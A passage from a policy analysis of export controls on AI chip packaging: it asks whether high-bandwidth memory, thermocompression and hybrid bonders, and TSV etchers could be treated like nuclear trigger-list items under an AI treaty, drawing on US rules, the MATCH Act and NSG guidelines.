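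Neither 3B001 nor 3B991 lists thermocompression or hybrid bonders. The bureau's explanation of what it put into 3B993 and 3B994 in 2024 doesn't mention them either, and describes only etching, deposition, lithography, annealing, cleaning, measurement and ion implantation. Even if an exporter decides that a modern bonder falls under 3B991, an ordinary Chinese packaging company can normally buy it without a licence.

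The thinning entry fits memory better than interposers, because HBM wafers end up much thinner than 100 micrometres, while interposers are about that thick. A note excludes machines that lap or polish only one side of a wafer. Interposer makers also need lithography, but their wiring is coarse compared with a processor's circuits, so many of their machines probably meet the 2.5-micrometre limit in 3B991 without coming near the limits in the stricter entries. The specific plating entry in 3B001 covers cobalt, while interposers and TSVs use copper.

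The bureau did, however, add a control on software for designing advanced packages that combine several chips. The software has to handle complex three-dimensional layouts and simulate problems such as signal loss and electromagnetic interference. CSIS lists this control among the country-wide ones. A Chinese designer may therefore need a licence for the software used to design a package, even though its packager needs none for the bonder used to assemble it.

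American policy in effect treats bonders as goods whose risk depends on the customer, so some Chinese companies still can't buy them freely. If a plant makes advanced memory dies and stacks them on the same site, an American exporter that knows this will probably need a licence under the end-use rule. The bureau also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that can receive specified goods only under licence. In December 2024 the bureau extended its jurisdiction to many foreign-made 3B991 tools when certain Chinese chipmakers on that list are involved, though it exempted exports from many allied countries.

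### Packagers as a checkpoint

American rules also use packaging companies to catch restricted processors. A packager or chip fabricator exporting an advanced logic chip must presume that the chip is a restricted AI chip unless it has grounds for treating it as something else. The NSG's catch-all control, by contrast, applies only where there is a reason for suspicion.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, made these presumptions harder to overcome by removing some of the routes available to chip designers in places that need a licence for AI chips. The bureau wanted more oversight of companies from certain countries when they use advanced plants elsewhere. A packager is a sensible place for such a check because it handles both the processor die and any HBM that goes beside it, even if the designer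 splits orders among several fabricators.

The same rule requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials see a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, so the buyer's nationality can again matter as much as the chip or its use.

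### Getting other suppliers to follow

Controls on packaging tools need cooperation from several countries. The Wassenaar Arrangement is the main international group for exports of conventional arms and of dual-use goods outside the nuclear, chemical, biological and missile fields. Like the NSG, it works by consensus and includes Russia. Some entries on the American list come from Wassenaar. In December 2024, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security added oxygen to an entry on crystal-growing equipment to match a Wassenaar decision. The bureau doesn't attribute the TSV entries to the group.

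The United States has instead pressured suppliers directly. Under its foreign direct product rules, it claims jurisdiction over certain chipmaking tools made abroad if they contain even one chip produced with American equipment, as practically every modern tool does. CSIS notes that 33 countries are exempt, including Japan and most EU countries. Another exemption is open to countries that adopt equivalent controls, which means listing the same item and reviewing licences in the same way. South Korea, Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan weren't among the 33 in 2024, and CSIS found that none of them had adopted equivalent controls.

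The arrangement gives allies little reason to control bonders. The American country-wide list has no entry for hybrid or thermocompression bonders, so Japan and the Netherlands can match it without adding one. A South Korean toolmaker may need American permission to sell a TSV etcher to China, but the country-wide rule doesn't cover its bonders.

Congress may soon tighten these controls through the MATCH Act. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, the bill would ban certain "chokepoint" machines for all of China and restrict a much wider range of goods for particular companies. The original bill named advanced lithography and cryogenic etching machines, but an amendment removed the blanket ban on the etching machines. A version from the spring also covered tools that etch TSVs and deposit material in them.

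The April version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) includes an unusual test for chokepoints, which would require officials to determine whether any country of concern makes comparable equipment in high volume. Unlike the NSG's tests, which depend on an item's purpose or capability, this one depends on whether the target country can replace the item. An unchanged machine could therefore drop out of the tier because a Chinese competitor had started making comparable machines in high volume. The April text requires annual reviews and expires after five years.

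The company-based part matters more for bonders. The April text would presume denial for any item that American law can reach, listed or not, if it is bound for a plant that officials identify as a key producer of advanced chips. According to the Office of Rep. Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, the bill as introduced covered every plant run by five Chinese groups, including CXMT, China's main DRAM maker. A bonder for CXMT would then face a presumption of denial even though no entry mentions bonders.

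The April text also requires licences for servicing equipment at those plants, which would let governments put pressure on a buyer that already owns the machines. The bureau's existing rule on software keys works similarly. If a company is added to the Entity List after buying a controlled program, its supplier may need a licence to renew the key. The NSG, by contrast, exempts maintenance software for items that a government has already licensed.

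By December 2026 the bill was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed news that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee supported it and related measures. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) described this support as the last approval the bills needed to be added to the defence bill. According to Faisal, allies would have 150 days to align their controls, down from 240 in the April text, and companies could service restricted machines in China with American permission.

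According to a Korean news report by 고 (2026), *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*, the US MATCH Act is expected to cause difficulties for the plants that Samsung and SK hynix run in China, but could help the two companies if it slows their Chinese rivals. A government whose companies might benefit in this way could support controls for commercial as well as security reasons, which would make it harder to persuade buyers that the rules are fair.

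Beijing objected to US chip curbs in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China has since drafted its own export controls, which reportedly cover wafer-bonding technology. If they do, both countries may restrict packaging know-how, and negotiators of an AI treaty couldn't assume that China would be the buyer.

### Denial or supply under conditions

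A treaty could borrow much of the technical content of these rules. The density formula and the etching parameters would work equally well for a buyer in China or Canada. The licensing policies are harder to borrow because they start from a list of countries. A Chinese AI company can't obtain modern HBM by opening its data centres to inspectors or accounting for every stack, because officials will still presume denial based on where it is headquartered.

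Suppliers normally provide trigger-list items in return for safeguards. American chip controls instead aim to slow China's efforts to produce advanced AI chips at home, as the bureau openly states. They give China no reason to reveal where its chips are and a strong reason to stockpile memory and develop its own machines.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the United States and China leading the same coalition, so it would need terms that both could accept as buyers and suppliers. License Exception HBM is the closest the current rules come to such terms. It lets a Chinese designer get memory if the other companies involved account for it, but the memory must be outdated and can't be for advanced AI chips.

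## Could high-bandwidth memory be treated as a trigger item?

American rules restrict stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) mainly because of who is buying them. To put HBM in a strict tier like the trigger list, an AI treaty would need a reason that applies to every buyer. The NSG uses the "especially designed or prepared" (EDP) test. In an AI version, HBM would meet the test if companies make it especially for processors that train and run large AI models. No published proposal appears to have applied this test to HBM, so this section does so as an exercise.

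### What the makers had in mind

Companies first made HBM for graphics. According to AI Frontiers, the processor designer AMD began the work in the mid-2000s and developed the memory with SK hynix. SK hynix produced the first HBM chip in December 2013. The first product to use it was AMD's Fiji graphics processor of 2015, mainly for video games. Nvidia followed in 2016 with the P100, a chip for data centres. Wang recounts that Samsung dissolved its HBM team in 2019 because demand was weak. This suggests that Samsung had not been designing the memory for an AI boom.

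HBM fails the EDP test if judged by its origins, but makers redesign it every few years and now design it for different customers. Samsung began mass production of HBM4 in early 2026. In June, TrendForce's *2Q26 HBM Market Dynamics and Forecast* (2026) named Nvidia as the largest consumer of HBM and Google's AI chips as a fast-growing source of demand, and reported that negotiations over 2027 contracts had already begun. A company that negotiates next year's sales with AI chip designers knows what its product will be used for. HBM4 could therefore probably pass the EDP test, though HBM2, which works in the same way, probably couldn't.

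HBM's high cost is also evidence of its purpose, as it is with hafnium-free zirconium for reactors. HBM takes roughly three to four times as many wafers per bit as DDR5, the ordinary memory in current servers and PCs, according to TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026). Few buyers would pay for that unless they needed the bandwidth, so HBM is likely to be used for demanding computing, though not necessarily for AI.

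### Where the stacks go

The best figure for 2025 is Epoch AI's estimate that four AI chip designers took over 90 percent of HBM supply by value. Some of the rest goes into other designers' AI chips. AI's share of the number of stacks may be lower than its share of their value, if older, cheaper stacks tend to go elsewhere. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* points out that scientists run simulations on the same kinds of chip that AI uses, so a stack inside an AMD or Nvidia chip may never do any AI work.

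Epoch AI's data stop at the end of 2025, and no comparable figure covers 2026, but the share has probably not fallen. TrendForce (2025) forecast in October that HBM consumption would grow by 70 percent in 2026, as designers sold more AI chips and put more memory in each. At that growth rate, if other buyers took a tenth of the supply in 2025 and the same amount in 2026, their share would drop to about 6 percent.

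HBM has uses outside AI, but they are small. The Next Platform mentions scientific computing and certain high-performance general-purpose processors. The networking equipment in TechInsights' title is for AI data centres, so that use is hardly independent of AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in its 2024 rule that some HBM may go into consumer electronics that raise no concern about advanced AI. Graphics cards for games, the original market for HBM, now generally use cheaper memory.

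### Arguments over the strict tier

A strict control is easier to run when few companies make the item. Three companies make nearly all HBM. Wang cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the two South Korean ones, SK hynix and Samsung, had more than 90 percent of the market in 2024. A handful of governments could therefore license nearly the whole supply, whereas the NSG has 48 member governments and still doesn't include every supplier.

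HBM makers might prefer this tier to the present rules. Samsung earned about a fifth of its HBM revenue in China in 2024, according to Wang, before American controls cut off those sales. Under a treaty modelled on the trigger list, a Chinese buyer that accepted the conditions could normally expect to be able to buy HBM.

HBM also comes in discrete stacks, which inspectors and analysts can count to estimate how many finished chips are possible. AI Frontiers reports that Chinese companies bought 6 million stacks from Samsung in the months when American controls looked imminent, and another 7 million in the month before the controls took effect. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million chips. An outsider can calculate this without knowing anything about Huawei's factories or how well its processors perform.

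A strict control would also not hurt most buyers of memory. Makers have been moving production from ordinary DRAM to HBM, which contributed to an estimated 50 percent rise in DRAM prices in the last quarter of 2025. If a treaty reduced HBM output, they could make several times as much ordinary DRAM from the same wafers.

The main objection is that memory isn't made for one particular use. A stack can hold a language model's parameters or a weather simulation's temperatures in the same cells, and you can't tell from its construction which one the designer expected. A centrifuge rotor, by contrast, has a shape and materials that suit separating isotopes and very little else. HBM makers also mostly follow published standards, which let any processor designer use the product. Since dual-use items can't meet the EDP test, a single scientific supercomputer that uses HBM might, on a literal reading,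 be enough to keep it off the strict list.

The trigger list includes heavy water and graphite, even though both have many non-nuclear uses. In one case, it also treats conformity with a published standard as evidence of an item's purpose. The entry for reactor coolant pumps in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* (2023) covers pumps certified to a particular section of an American engineering code or to an equivalent standard. Conformity with an HBM standard could similarly indicate what a memory stack is for.

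A more serious difficulty is that much of the evidence about HBM's purpose comes from who buys it rather than how it is designed. If a games console maker adopted HBM, the stacks would be the same, but the case for listing them would be weaker.

### A reactor part or a counted material?

The trigger list covers both equipment and nuclear material, and HBM could be treated like either. A memory stack resembles a reactor part in that it sits inside a larger machine that can't work properly without it. A treaty could draw a boundary around an AI chip's package, as the NSG does around a reactor vessel, and list HBM as a component, like a control rod.

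Under this model, the records would cover individual transfers, so nobody would need to know how many stacks a country held in total. For each shipment, the exporter would declare the type and number of stacks, the buyer and the packaging plant, and the buyer's government would give its assurances. Once the stacks were in finished chips, the file on that shipment could close.

Trigger-list treatment suits items that a buyer needs in small numbers, such as reactor vessels. It suits high-bandwidth memory less well, because a shipment of 40 stacks could supply a university laboratory, while 40,000 could supply 5,000 AI chips. Some NSG entries already take quantity into account. The entry for the zirconium tubes that hold reactor fuel applies only above 10 kilograms. The centrifuge section of the IAEA's 2016 text notes that some stationary parts are easy to make but that a plant needs very many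 of them, so the quantity can indicate the end use.

The other model is nuclear material, for which quantity matters from the start. The guidelines don't apply to exports to one country in one calendar year below these limits:

- 50 effective grams of special fissionable material;
- 500 kilograms of natural uranium;
- 1,000 kilograms of depleted uranium;
- 1,000 kilograms of thorium.

An HBM entry could have a similar annual allowance. If it were 800 stacks, a country could import enough undeclared memory each year to build 100 chips with eight stacks each, or 1,000 such chips in a decade. Negotiators would have to account for this accumulation when setting the allowance.

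Counting HBM as a material would require a running balance at every site that holds loose stacks:

closing stock = opening stock + receipts − stacks in chips shipped − scrapped stacks

Suppose a packaging plant starts the month with 2,000 stacks, receives 10,000, ships chips that contain 9,600 and scraps 100. It should have 2,300 left. If a count finds 2,250, then 50 stacks are missing, enough for six chips. Serial numbers would identify the missing stacks, and the memory maker's shipping records would provide a check on the plant's own. Few plants would need to be tracked, at least at first, because TSMC had about 90 percent of CoWoS packaging capacity in late 2024, according to Wang.

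High-bandwidth memory stacks are easier to account for than uranium because they can be counted one by one. Operators of nuclear plants have to measure powders, liquids and gases, and some material always sticks to the equipment, so their records never exactly match what is there. Scrap would be the weak point in accounting for stacks, because a dishonest manufacturer could report good stacks as broken. The treaty would have to require manufacturers to keep rejected stacks until someone had verified and destroyed them.

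A plain count would also treat an old stack and a new one as equal. Nuclear accounting avoids a similar problem by using "effective" grams, which give highly enriched uranium more weight than low-enriched uranium. For HBM, the natural weight is bandwidth. An HBM4 stack has twice the bandwidth of an HBM3E stack, so a ledger in gigabytes per second would give it twice the weight. Capacity also matters, but records could list it separately.

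### How dense is each generation?

A purpose test still needs some measurable boundary, and the American formula for memory bandwidth density is the obvious candidate. For HBM4, SK hynix's figures give

2,048 GB/s ÷ (12.8 mm × 11 mm) = 2,048 ÷ 140.8 ≈ 14.5 GB/s per mm²

Figures for older generations are less exact. The Next Platform estimated that the memory dies measure 100 to 125 square millimetres and that HBM2 has a bandwidth density of 3.1 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. At the smaller area, this implies a bandwidth of about 310 gigabytes a second. No separate area is available for HBM3E, so its range in the table is based on 100 square millimetres and the footprint of HBM4.

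| Generation | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density (GB/s per mm²) | Position against the American thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | About 310 | 100–125 | 2.5–3.1 | Above 2, below 3.3 |
| HBM2E | 461 | 100–125 | 3.7–4.6 | Above both |
| HBM3E | 1,024 | 100–141 | 7.3–10.2 | Above both |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 141 | 14.5 | Above both |

The uncertainty about area makes no difference to HBM3E or HBM4, which are far above both thresholds, but it could matter for HBM2E. A stack with a bandwidth of 461 gigabytes a second falls below the 3.3 threshold if its area is more than about 140 square millimetres, roughly the size of an HBM4 stack. A treaty would therefore have to define the area (as that of the largest die, for example, or of the whole stack with its resin), just as the NSG's machine-tool entry specifies how to test accuracy.

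The American formula's other weakness is that it uses the area of the package if the stack is already in one. A single HBM3E stack drops to a density of 2 in a package of 512 square millimetres, a square less than 23 millimetres on each side. No engineer would choose such a large package for one stack, but a smuggler could easily have one made, so the loophole is bigger than it appears from the densities in the table. Always using the stack's own area would close the loophole.

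### Stacks already joined to a processor

The American entry for HBM doesn't cover stacks already packaged with a processor. According to AI Frontiers, several Taiwanese companies reportedly exploited this in late 2024 and early 2025 by loosely attaching Samsung's HBM to very simple processors that appeared to comply with the rules, so that buyers in China could remove the memory. The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks the practice has stopped, because the companies' revenues have returned to normal. That evidence is indirect, and the incentive to try something similar remains.

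Nuclear suppliers worry about sellers who take a listed item apart to avoid the controls, but here the sellers built the item into something harmless. The material model handles this well because the balance doesn't depend on what the memory is attached to, so eight stacks on a very simple processor would still count as eight stacks. A stack would leave the ledger for loose memory only when it was entered in another ledger as part of a recorded AI chip.

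A treaty could also set a limit on the finished product's memory bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) used such a limit in a January rule on sales to China and Macau. Certain chips can now get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial if their computing performance is below a set limit and their total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. A treaty could use the same bandwidth limit to trigger controls instead of relaxing them. Eight HBM3E stacks supply 8,192 gigabytes a second and would exceed it even on a very simple processor. Six supply only 6,144, so a smuggler could stay under the limit by using six. The limit would be useful as a second check, but it would not be a good substitute for counting stacks.

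### Unusual stacks and custom base dies

A maker could depart from the standards published by JEDEC, an industry body, and call the result something other than HBM. This is plausible, since Huawei announced "proprietary" HBM in September 2025. The American entry would still cover such memory if it was dense enough, and an EDP entry would cover it if the maker had designed it for AI processors. A treaty shouldn't define HBM by conformity with a standard, because that would exclude non-conforming stacks, though conformity can be evidence that a stack belongs on the list.

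The base die at the bottom of the stack is harder to classify. The American entry counts a stack on its base die as memory, but it describes that die as a control interface with circuits for sending and receiving signals. If a customer has its own functions added to the die, perhaps including some computing, the stack starts to resemble a small processor with memory on top. An exporter might then argue that the stack's main function is processing and that the HBM entry no longer applies.

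The purpose test gives a clearer answer than the technical one. A base die customised for a particular AI chip is much better evidence of design purpose than a standard one, because it may be of little use to anyone else. Customisation could take a stack out of the American entry, but would place the stack more firmly in an EDP entry. The treaty text only has to specify that extra functions in the base die don't change a stack's status.

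### Memory that could take HBM's place

Listing HBM would encourage designers to look for alternatives, and the nearest is graphics DRAM. High-end AI chips rely heavily on HBM, but TrendForce found that mid-range ones mainly use graphics DRAM. TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) names GDDR7, the latest graphics DRAM, alongside HBM as a main source of AI's demand for memory.

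Graphics memory would fail the EDP test because its main purpose is graphics. It should also fall below the density limit, as it connects to the processor across a circuit board and has far fewer data lines than high-bandwidth memory. Low-power memory, the kind in phones, is an even worse candidate for a strict list, since a control on it would affect billions of ordinary devices. A designer who switches to either kind gives up bandwidth and will probably need more chips for the same work. The control on high-bandwidth memory would still help the treaty, because more chips are harder to hide, but it wouldn't prevent the work.

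Some designs don't depend on HBM. Cerebras, for example, puts its main working memory on the processor. This memory isn't DRAM, so neither a count of HBM stacks nor a limit on total DRAM bandwidth would cover it. A state can also reach high performance with older technology if it builds on a large enough scale. The Next Platform describes two Chinese supercomputers from 2021 that reached the highest class of performance with 14-nanometre processors, at least one of them apparently with ordinary DDR4 memory. These machines were built for scientific computing and would be much less efficient at running a large language model.

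None of these substitutes belongs in an HBM entry, so a treaty would have to cover them through its rules on processors and finished chips. HBM is a good marker for the current leading designs, but a treaty that relied on it alone would gradually push AI developers towards designs without it.

### Wording for an entry

On balance, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) fits the stricter, trigger-list tier, but as an item counted by quantity rather than as the equivalent of a reactor part. The "especially designed or prepared" test supports this for recent generations of HBM but is doubtful for HBM2, so the entry shouldn't depend on purpose alone. The NSG lists offer two ways to combine a technical specification with a use.

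One rule in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines controls graphite and heavy water for use in reactors. It covers heavy water only when a country receives more than 200 kilograms of deuterium atoms in a year for that use. Uranium and thorium are controlled by default, and are exempt only if the government is satisfied that the buyer will use them solely in non-nuclear activities, such as making alloys or ceramics.

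HBM should follow the uranium rule. Nearly all of it goes into AI chips, so it makes sense to assume that use and let the few other buyers show otherwise. The heavy-water rule would invite every buyer to claim to be building a weather computer. An entry might read:

> This entry covers stacked dynamic random-access memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the stack's area, whether or not it conforms to a published standard and whatever other functions its base die performs. A stack remains covered until it forms part of an AI chip recorded under this treaty. The entry does not apply to exports below each country's annual allowance, or to stacks that the exporting government is satisfied will be used only in products other than AI chips.

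The lower American threshold suits this purpose better. A limit of 3.3 would leave out HBM2, which Nvidia used in its 2017 V100 AI chip, and a state could combine many old stacks to match the bandwidth of a few new ones. If the ledger counts bandwidth, including HBM2 has little downside, because about seven HBM2 stacks would count the same as one HBM4 stack.

The exemption for other products would need the closest monitoring. A supercomputer for climate research may use the same chips as an AI company, so its memory shouldn't be exempt merely because the buyer is a scientist. The exemption should depend on the product that contains the memory, which an inspector can examine, rather than on how the buyer promises to use it.

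Negotiators should also review the entry, perhaps every few years, against data on where the stacks go. If HBM found a mass market outside AI, exempt sales would eventually outnumber non-exempt ones. A licence based on end use would then make more sense, so HBM would belong on the dual-use list.

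## In which tier would bonders and interposer tools fall?

A state that can't buy enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could try to buy the machines that make it, starting with a bonder. The data sheet for the *Datacon 8800 TC advanced*, a bonder from the Dutch packaging-machine maker Besi, gives a top speed of 1,000 dies an hour and an uptime above 95 percent. At those rates, one machine would place about 8.3 million dies a year. With 12 memory dies in each HBM4 stack, that is almost 700,000 stacks, enough for about 87,000 AI chips that use eight stacks each. Real production lines run well below a maker's top speed, but even at a tenth of it, one bonder could stack the memory for more than 8,000 AI chips a year.

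Bonders and interposer tools therefore matter at least as much as HBM, though they may not belong in the same tier. No published proposal appears to assign either to a tier, so the placements here are illustrative.

The nuclear lists contain precedents for both tiers. A centrifuge rotor is a trigger-list item, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 2 Guidelines* (2023) put the equipment for making and assembling rotors on the dual-use list. But equipment designed to make reactor fuel is on the trigger list. Bonders for HBM are therefore dual-use goods if HBM is like a rotor, but they look more like fuel-making equipment if HBM is a counted material, like uranium.

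On either view, a machine could join the trigger tier only if its maker especially designed or prepared it for HBM or for AI chips. A machine that fails this test could still fall in the dual-use tier if it is significant and controllable.

### Thermocompression bonders

South Korean companies make most of the thermocompression bonders used for HBM. Hanmi Semiconductor took 71.2 percent of revenue in the first three quarters of 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Secures 71% Global Market Share in TC Bonders This Year* (2025). Samsung's subsidiary SEMES had 13.1 percent, and ASMPT of Singapore and Yamaha Robotics of Japan had 5.6 percent each. Hanmi publicised these figures, but they come from the research firm TechInsights.

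Hanmi's revenue of $247.7 million implies a total market of about $348 million over nine months. Prices vary, but SemiAnalysis once estimated that an advanced machine costs about $1.25 million, so the makers may have sold fewer than 300. A few governments could examine that many sales one by one. They would need Singapore's help, and Singapore isn't among the NSG members that the IAEA listed in 2019.

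Thermocompression bonders have uses outside HBM, and those uses came first. ASMPT's bonders originally joined chips to substrates, and only later to wafers. ASMPT shipped its 250th bonder in February 2021, before the AI boom, and reports more than 500 in mass production (ASMPT, 2026). According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei experimented with thermocompression for phone chips. More recent demand is closer to AI. I-Connect007's *ASMPT Wins New Orders for Nineteen Chip-to-Substrate TCB Tools* describes an order for machines that will mount large logic chips, and links the market's growth to AI and high-performance computing.

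Manufacturers of most other products avoid thermocompression bonders because of their cost. SemiAnalysis estimates that an ordinary flip-chip machine costs about $450,000 and places 3,000 to 10,000 dies an hour, compared with 500 to 1,000 for an advanced thermocompression bonder. Manufacturers accept the slower, more expensive machine for thin dies or closely spaced connections, and HBM has both.

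Some of these bonders are clearly made for HBM. *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch* (Chiang, 2026) reported that Hanmi was showing its TC Bonder 4, for producing HBM4, alongside five separate systems for mounting chips on interposers. The TC Bonder 4 would probably pass an AI version of the EDP test. Besi's machine does both jobs. It can stack dies or set them side by side, on wafers, strips or carriers. ASMPT's *FIREBIRD Series* calls its bonder "field configurable" for different kinds of substrate, so a customer can reconfigure it after delivery.

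A strict control on bonders designed for HBM would therefore cover Hanmi's machine and might miss the other two, even though ASMPT says its own has been proven on stacks of 16 dies. Buyers would order the general model instead. Much of the difference between an HBM bonder and a general one is in the settings, such as how hard the machine presses and how fast it heats and cools. Besi's machine stores these settings separately as a "recipe" that a user can move to another machine, so a working HBM recipe may be harder to obtain than the bonder. A treaty could control recipes as know-how, although a file is much easier to smuggle than a machine.

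Thermocompression bonders fit the dual-use tier better. They are significant and, for now, controllable. Supply is also tight. Hsiao (2026), in *Hanmi Semiconductor speeds up HBM tool output and plants US flag*, reported Hanmi's warning that demand could exceed supply from 2027. A maker with a full order book loses little by refusing a doubtful customer. Customers also depend on the makers for support. Hanmi had about 60 engineers working at SK hynix until it recalled them in April 2025, according to TrendForce, apparently in protest at SK hynix's purchases from a rival.

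That rival, Hanwha Semitech, shows why the position may not last. A company profile from the trade association SEMI says Hanwha began in 1989 with machines that mount components on circuit boards, then introduced a flip-chip bonder in 2009 and a thermocompression bonder in 2025. Other makers of ordinary assembly equipment could follow the same path.

China has already bought some of these machines. TrendForce (2025) cited a Korean report that orders for thermocompression bonders were rising as Chinese companies expanded production of HBM2. According to Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Unveils '2.5D TC Bonder' for the First Time* (2026), Hanmi unveiled its bonders for silicon interposers at a Shanghai trade fair in March 2026. A treaty would therefore have to begin with each country declaring the bonders it already owns.

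### Could a state use mass reflow instead?

SK hynix, the largest producer using mass reflow, still buys thermocompression bonders for its HBM lines from Hanmi, Hanwha and ASMPT, probably to place and fix each die before the oven melts the solder. Mass reflow may therefore not be a way around a control on these bonders, even though reflow ovens are common in electronics factories.

A less demanding producer might use a flip-chip bonder. Besi's *Datacon 8800 FC QUANTUM advanced* describes one that places up to 10,000 dies an hour to within 5 micrometres, and DirectIndustry's *Flip-chip die bonder Datacon 8800 FC QUANTUM advanced* presents it as a machine for mass reflow. Its placement errors are two and a half times those of Besi's thermocompression bonder, but the surface tension of the melted solder corrects some of them by pulling each die towards the right position. A state could perhaps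 make early generations of HBM this way, because their connections are further apart. A white paper by ASMPT explains that the connections between dies get closer from HBM3E to HBM4 and HBM5, so the method would be harder to use with each new generation.

Flip-chip bonders and reflow ovens fail both tests for the dual-use tier. Packaging companies around the world use them for phone, car and computer chips, so requiring a licence would delay a lot of trade to prevent a rather unlikely form of HBM production. A catch-all control would be enough. Newer flip-chip bonders made for AI packages complicate this. Wang (2026), in *Hanmi targets advanced packaging market with FC Bonder 3.5*, describes one for sale to chip manufacturers and packaging companies. But these machines mount finished memory on an interposer, so a packager can't make much use of them for AI chips without HBM stacks, which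 would already be counted under the treaty.

### Hybrid bonders

Hybrid bonders come in two kinds that belong in different tiers. Wafer-to-wafer machines join two whole wafers, which a factory then cuts into pairs of dies. Die-to-wafer machines place separate dies on a wafer.

Wafer-to-wafer bonding is already a high-volume process for image sensors, the chips in phone cameras, and for 3D flash memory, according to Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *ASML Is Building a Hybrid Bonding Tool*. EV Group of Austria is a leading maker of the machines. The method is less suitable for HBM because the manufacturer can't choose which dies meet. If 95 percent of the dies on every wafer work, the share of 12-die stacks with no faulty die is

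0.95¹² ≈ 54 percent,

whereas about 90 percent of two-layer products would have two good dies. With die-to-wafer bonding, a manufacturer can test the dies first and discard the bad ones.

A licence requirement for wafer-to-wafer bonders would affect cameras and flash drives far more than AI. The bonders should stay off the list for now, subject to a catch-all control. Zhang and colleagues expect DRAM makers to adopt wafer-to-wafer bonding next, and negotiators would have to reconsider if they do.

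China would be one of the suppliers of bonding technology. *China's draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix's reported patent licensing* (Downing, 2026) reports that a draft Chinese rule would require Beijing's approval for exports of the technology for bonding 3D flash wafers. The draft classes this technology under AI chip design and also covers DRAM, but does not cover finished chips or drives. It could interfere with patent licences that YMTC, China's main flash maker, has reportedly agreed with Samsung and SK hynix. Two of the three big HBM producers may therefore need Chinese permission for a bonding method that they could later want to use for memory.

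Die-to-wafer machines are closer to AI hardware, though manufacturers have so far used them in volume only for logic chips. AMD has used them since 2022 to stack extra memory on some processors. In TSMC's version of the process, the copper connections are about 6 micrometres apart, which allows almost 28,000 per square millimetre.

Industry sources disagree about when HBM makers will need hybrid bonders. Zhang and colleagues think it won't be before 2029, "if at all". SEMES's research chief expects full use after HBM5, according to *세메스 "HBM5 이후 하이브리드 본딩 툴 본격 사용* (권, 2026), but SEMES is developing a hybrid bonder and has an interest in the prediction. *SK hynix hybrid bonding push signals next phase of HBM packaging race* (Yu, 2026) reported in July that SK hynix is preparing early. Samsung was planning a line of about 50 die-to-wafer bonders that month, according to *Samsung weighs Besi's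 Korean rivals for 50-bonder hybrid bonding line* (Wang, 2026). A purchase plan is better evidence than a forecast, but the line is for logic chips as well as HBM, so Samsung could build it and still wait to use it for memory.

Hybrid bonders would matter even if HBM never needed them. Hsiao (2026), in *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding*, explains that Chinese companies lack the tools for the most advanced transistors and see denser stacking as one of the few other ways to narrow the performance gap. For a state in that position, a hybrid bonder could partly make up for a less advanced processor plant.

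Die-to-wafer bonders are also unusually controllable at present, because the Dutch company Besi is the only one whose machines run in volume production. 권 (2026) reports in *어플라이드, 베시 지분 20%로…AI칩 '하이브리드 본딩' 경쟁 가열* that its competitors are getting closer. Hanwha finished its second-generation machine in February 2026, and Hanmi plans to open a hybrid bonder factory in the first half of 2027. LG Electronics reportedly aims for mass production by 2028, according to TrendForce. Zhang and colleagues infer from 27 groups of patent filings that ASML, the Dutch lithography company, is also developing a machine. A treaty could list these machines most easily now, while Besi has no rival in volume production and few factories depend on them.

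Converting a cheaper machine into a die-to-wafer hybrid bonder would be much harder than adapting a thermocompression bonder for HBM, because a workshop would have to replace most of what makes the machine valuable. Besi's *Datacon 8800 CHAMEO ultra plus AC* lists an accuracy of 100 nanometres for its hybrid bonder, while *Datacon 8800 CHAMEO advanced* lists 5 micrometres for a similarly named machine, which is 50 times worse. The hybrid bonder also keeps its working area about 100 times cleaner than the optional clean-room version of the other machine, since a speck of dust can hold two bonding surfaces apart.

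Despite these differences, the hybrid bonder belongs in the dual-use tier with the thermocompression bonder. It isn't especially designed for AI chips, since the same model can assemble a desktop processor or an AI accelerator.

### Etchers, grinders and temporary bonders

Etchers for through-silicon vias (TSVs) would fall in the dual-use tier. They can't pass a strict purpose test, because makers of image sensors and of the small motion sensors in phones also need to etch deep holes in silicon, but they do have measurable properties that matter for HBM. A treaty could adopt the existing American limits on the depth, evenness and speed of etching, and add a standard test hole, perhaps 5 micrometres wide and 50 deep. Every etcher manufacturer would then have to report its machines' etching speed for the same hole.

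How controllable TSV etchers are depends on who joins the treaty. Lam Research and Applied Materials are important American makers, but the Chinese companies AMEC and Naura also make etchers. Both are expanding into packaging, according to *中 반도체 장비사, 전공정 넘어 후공정까지 국산화 속도* (박, 2026). They and the polishing specialist Hwatsing are applying their experience in etching, deposition and polishing to hybrid bonding, dicing and thinning. If China joined the treaty, its government could license these companies' sales. Otherwise, a control on TSV etchers would mainly move orders from American companies to Chinese ones.

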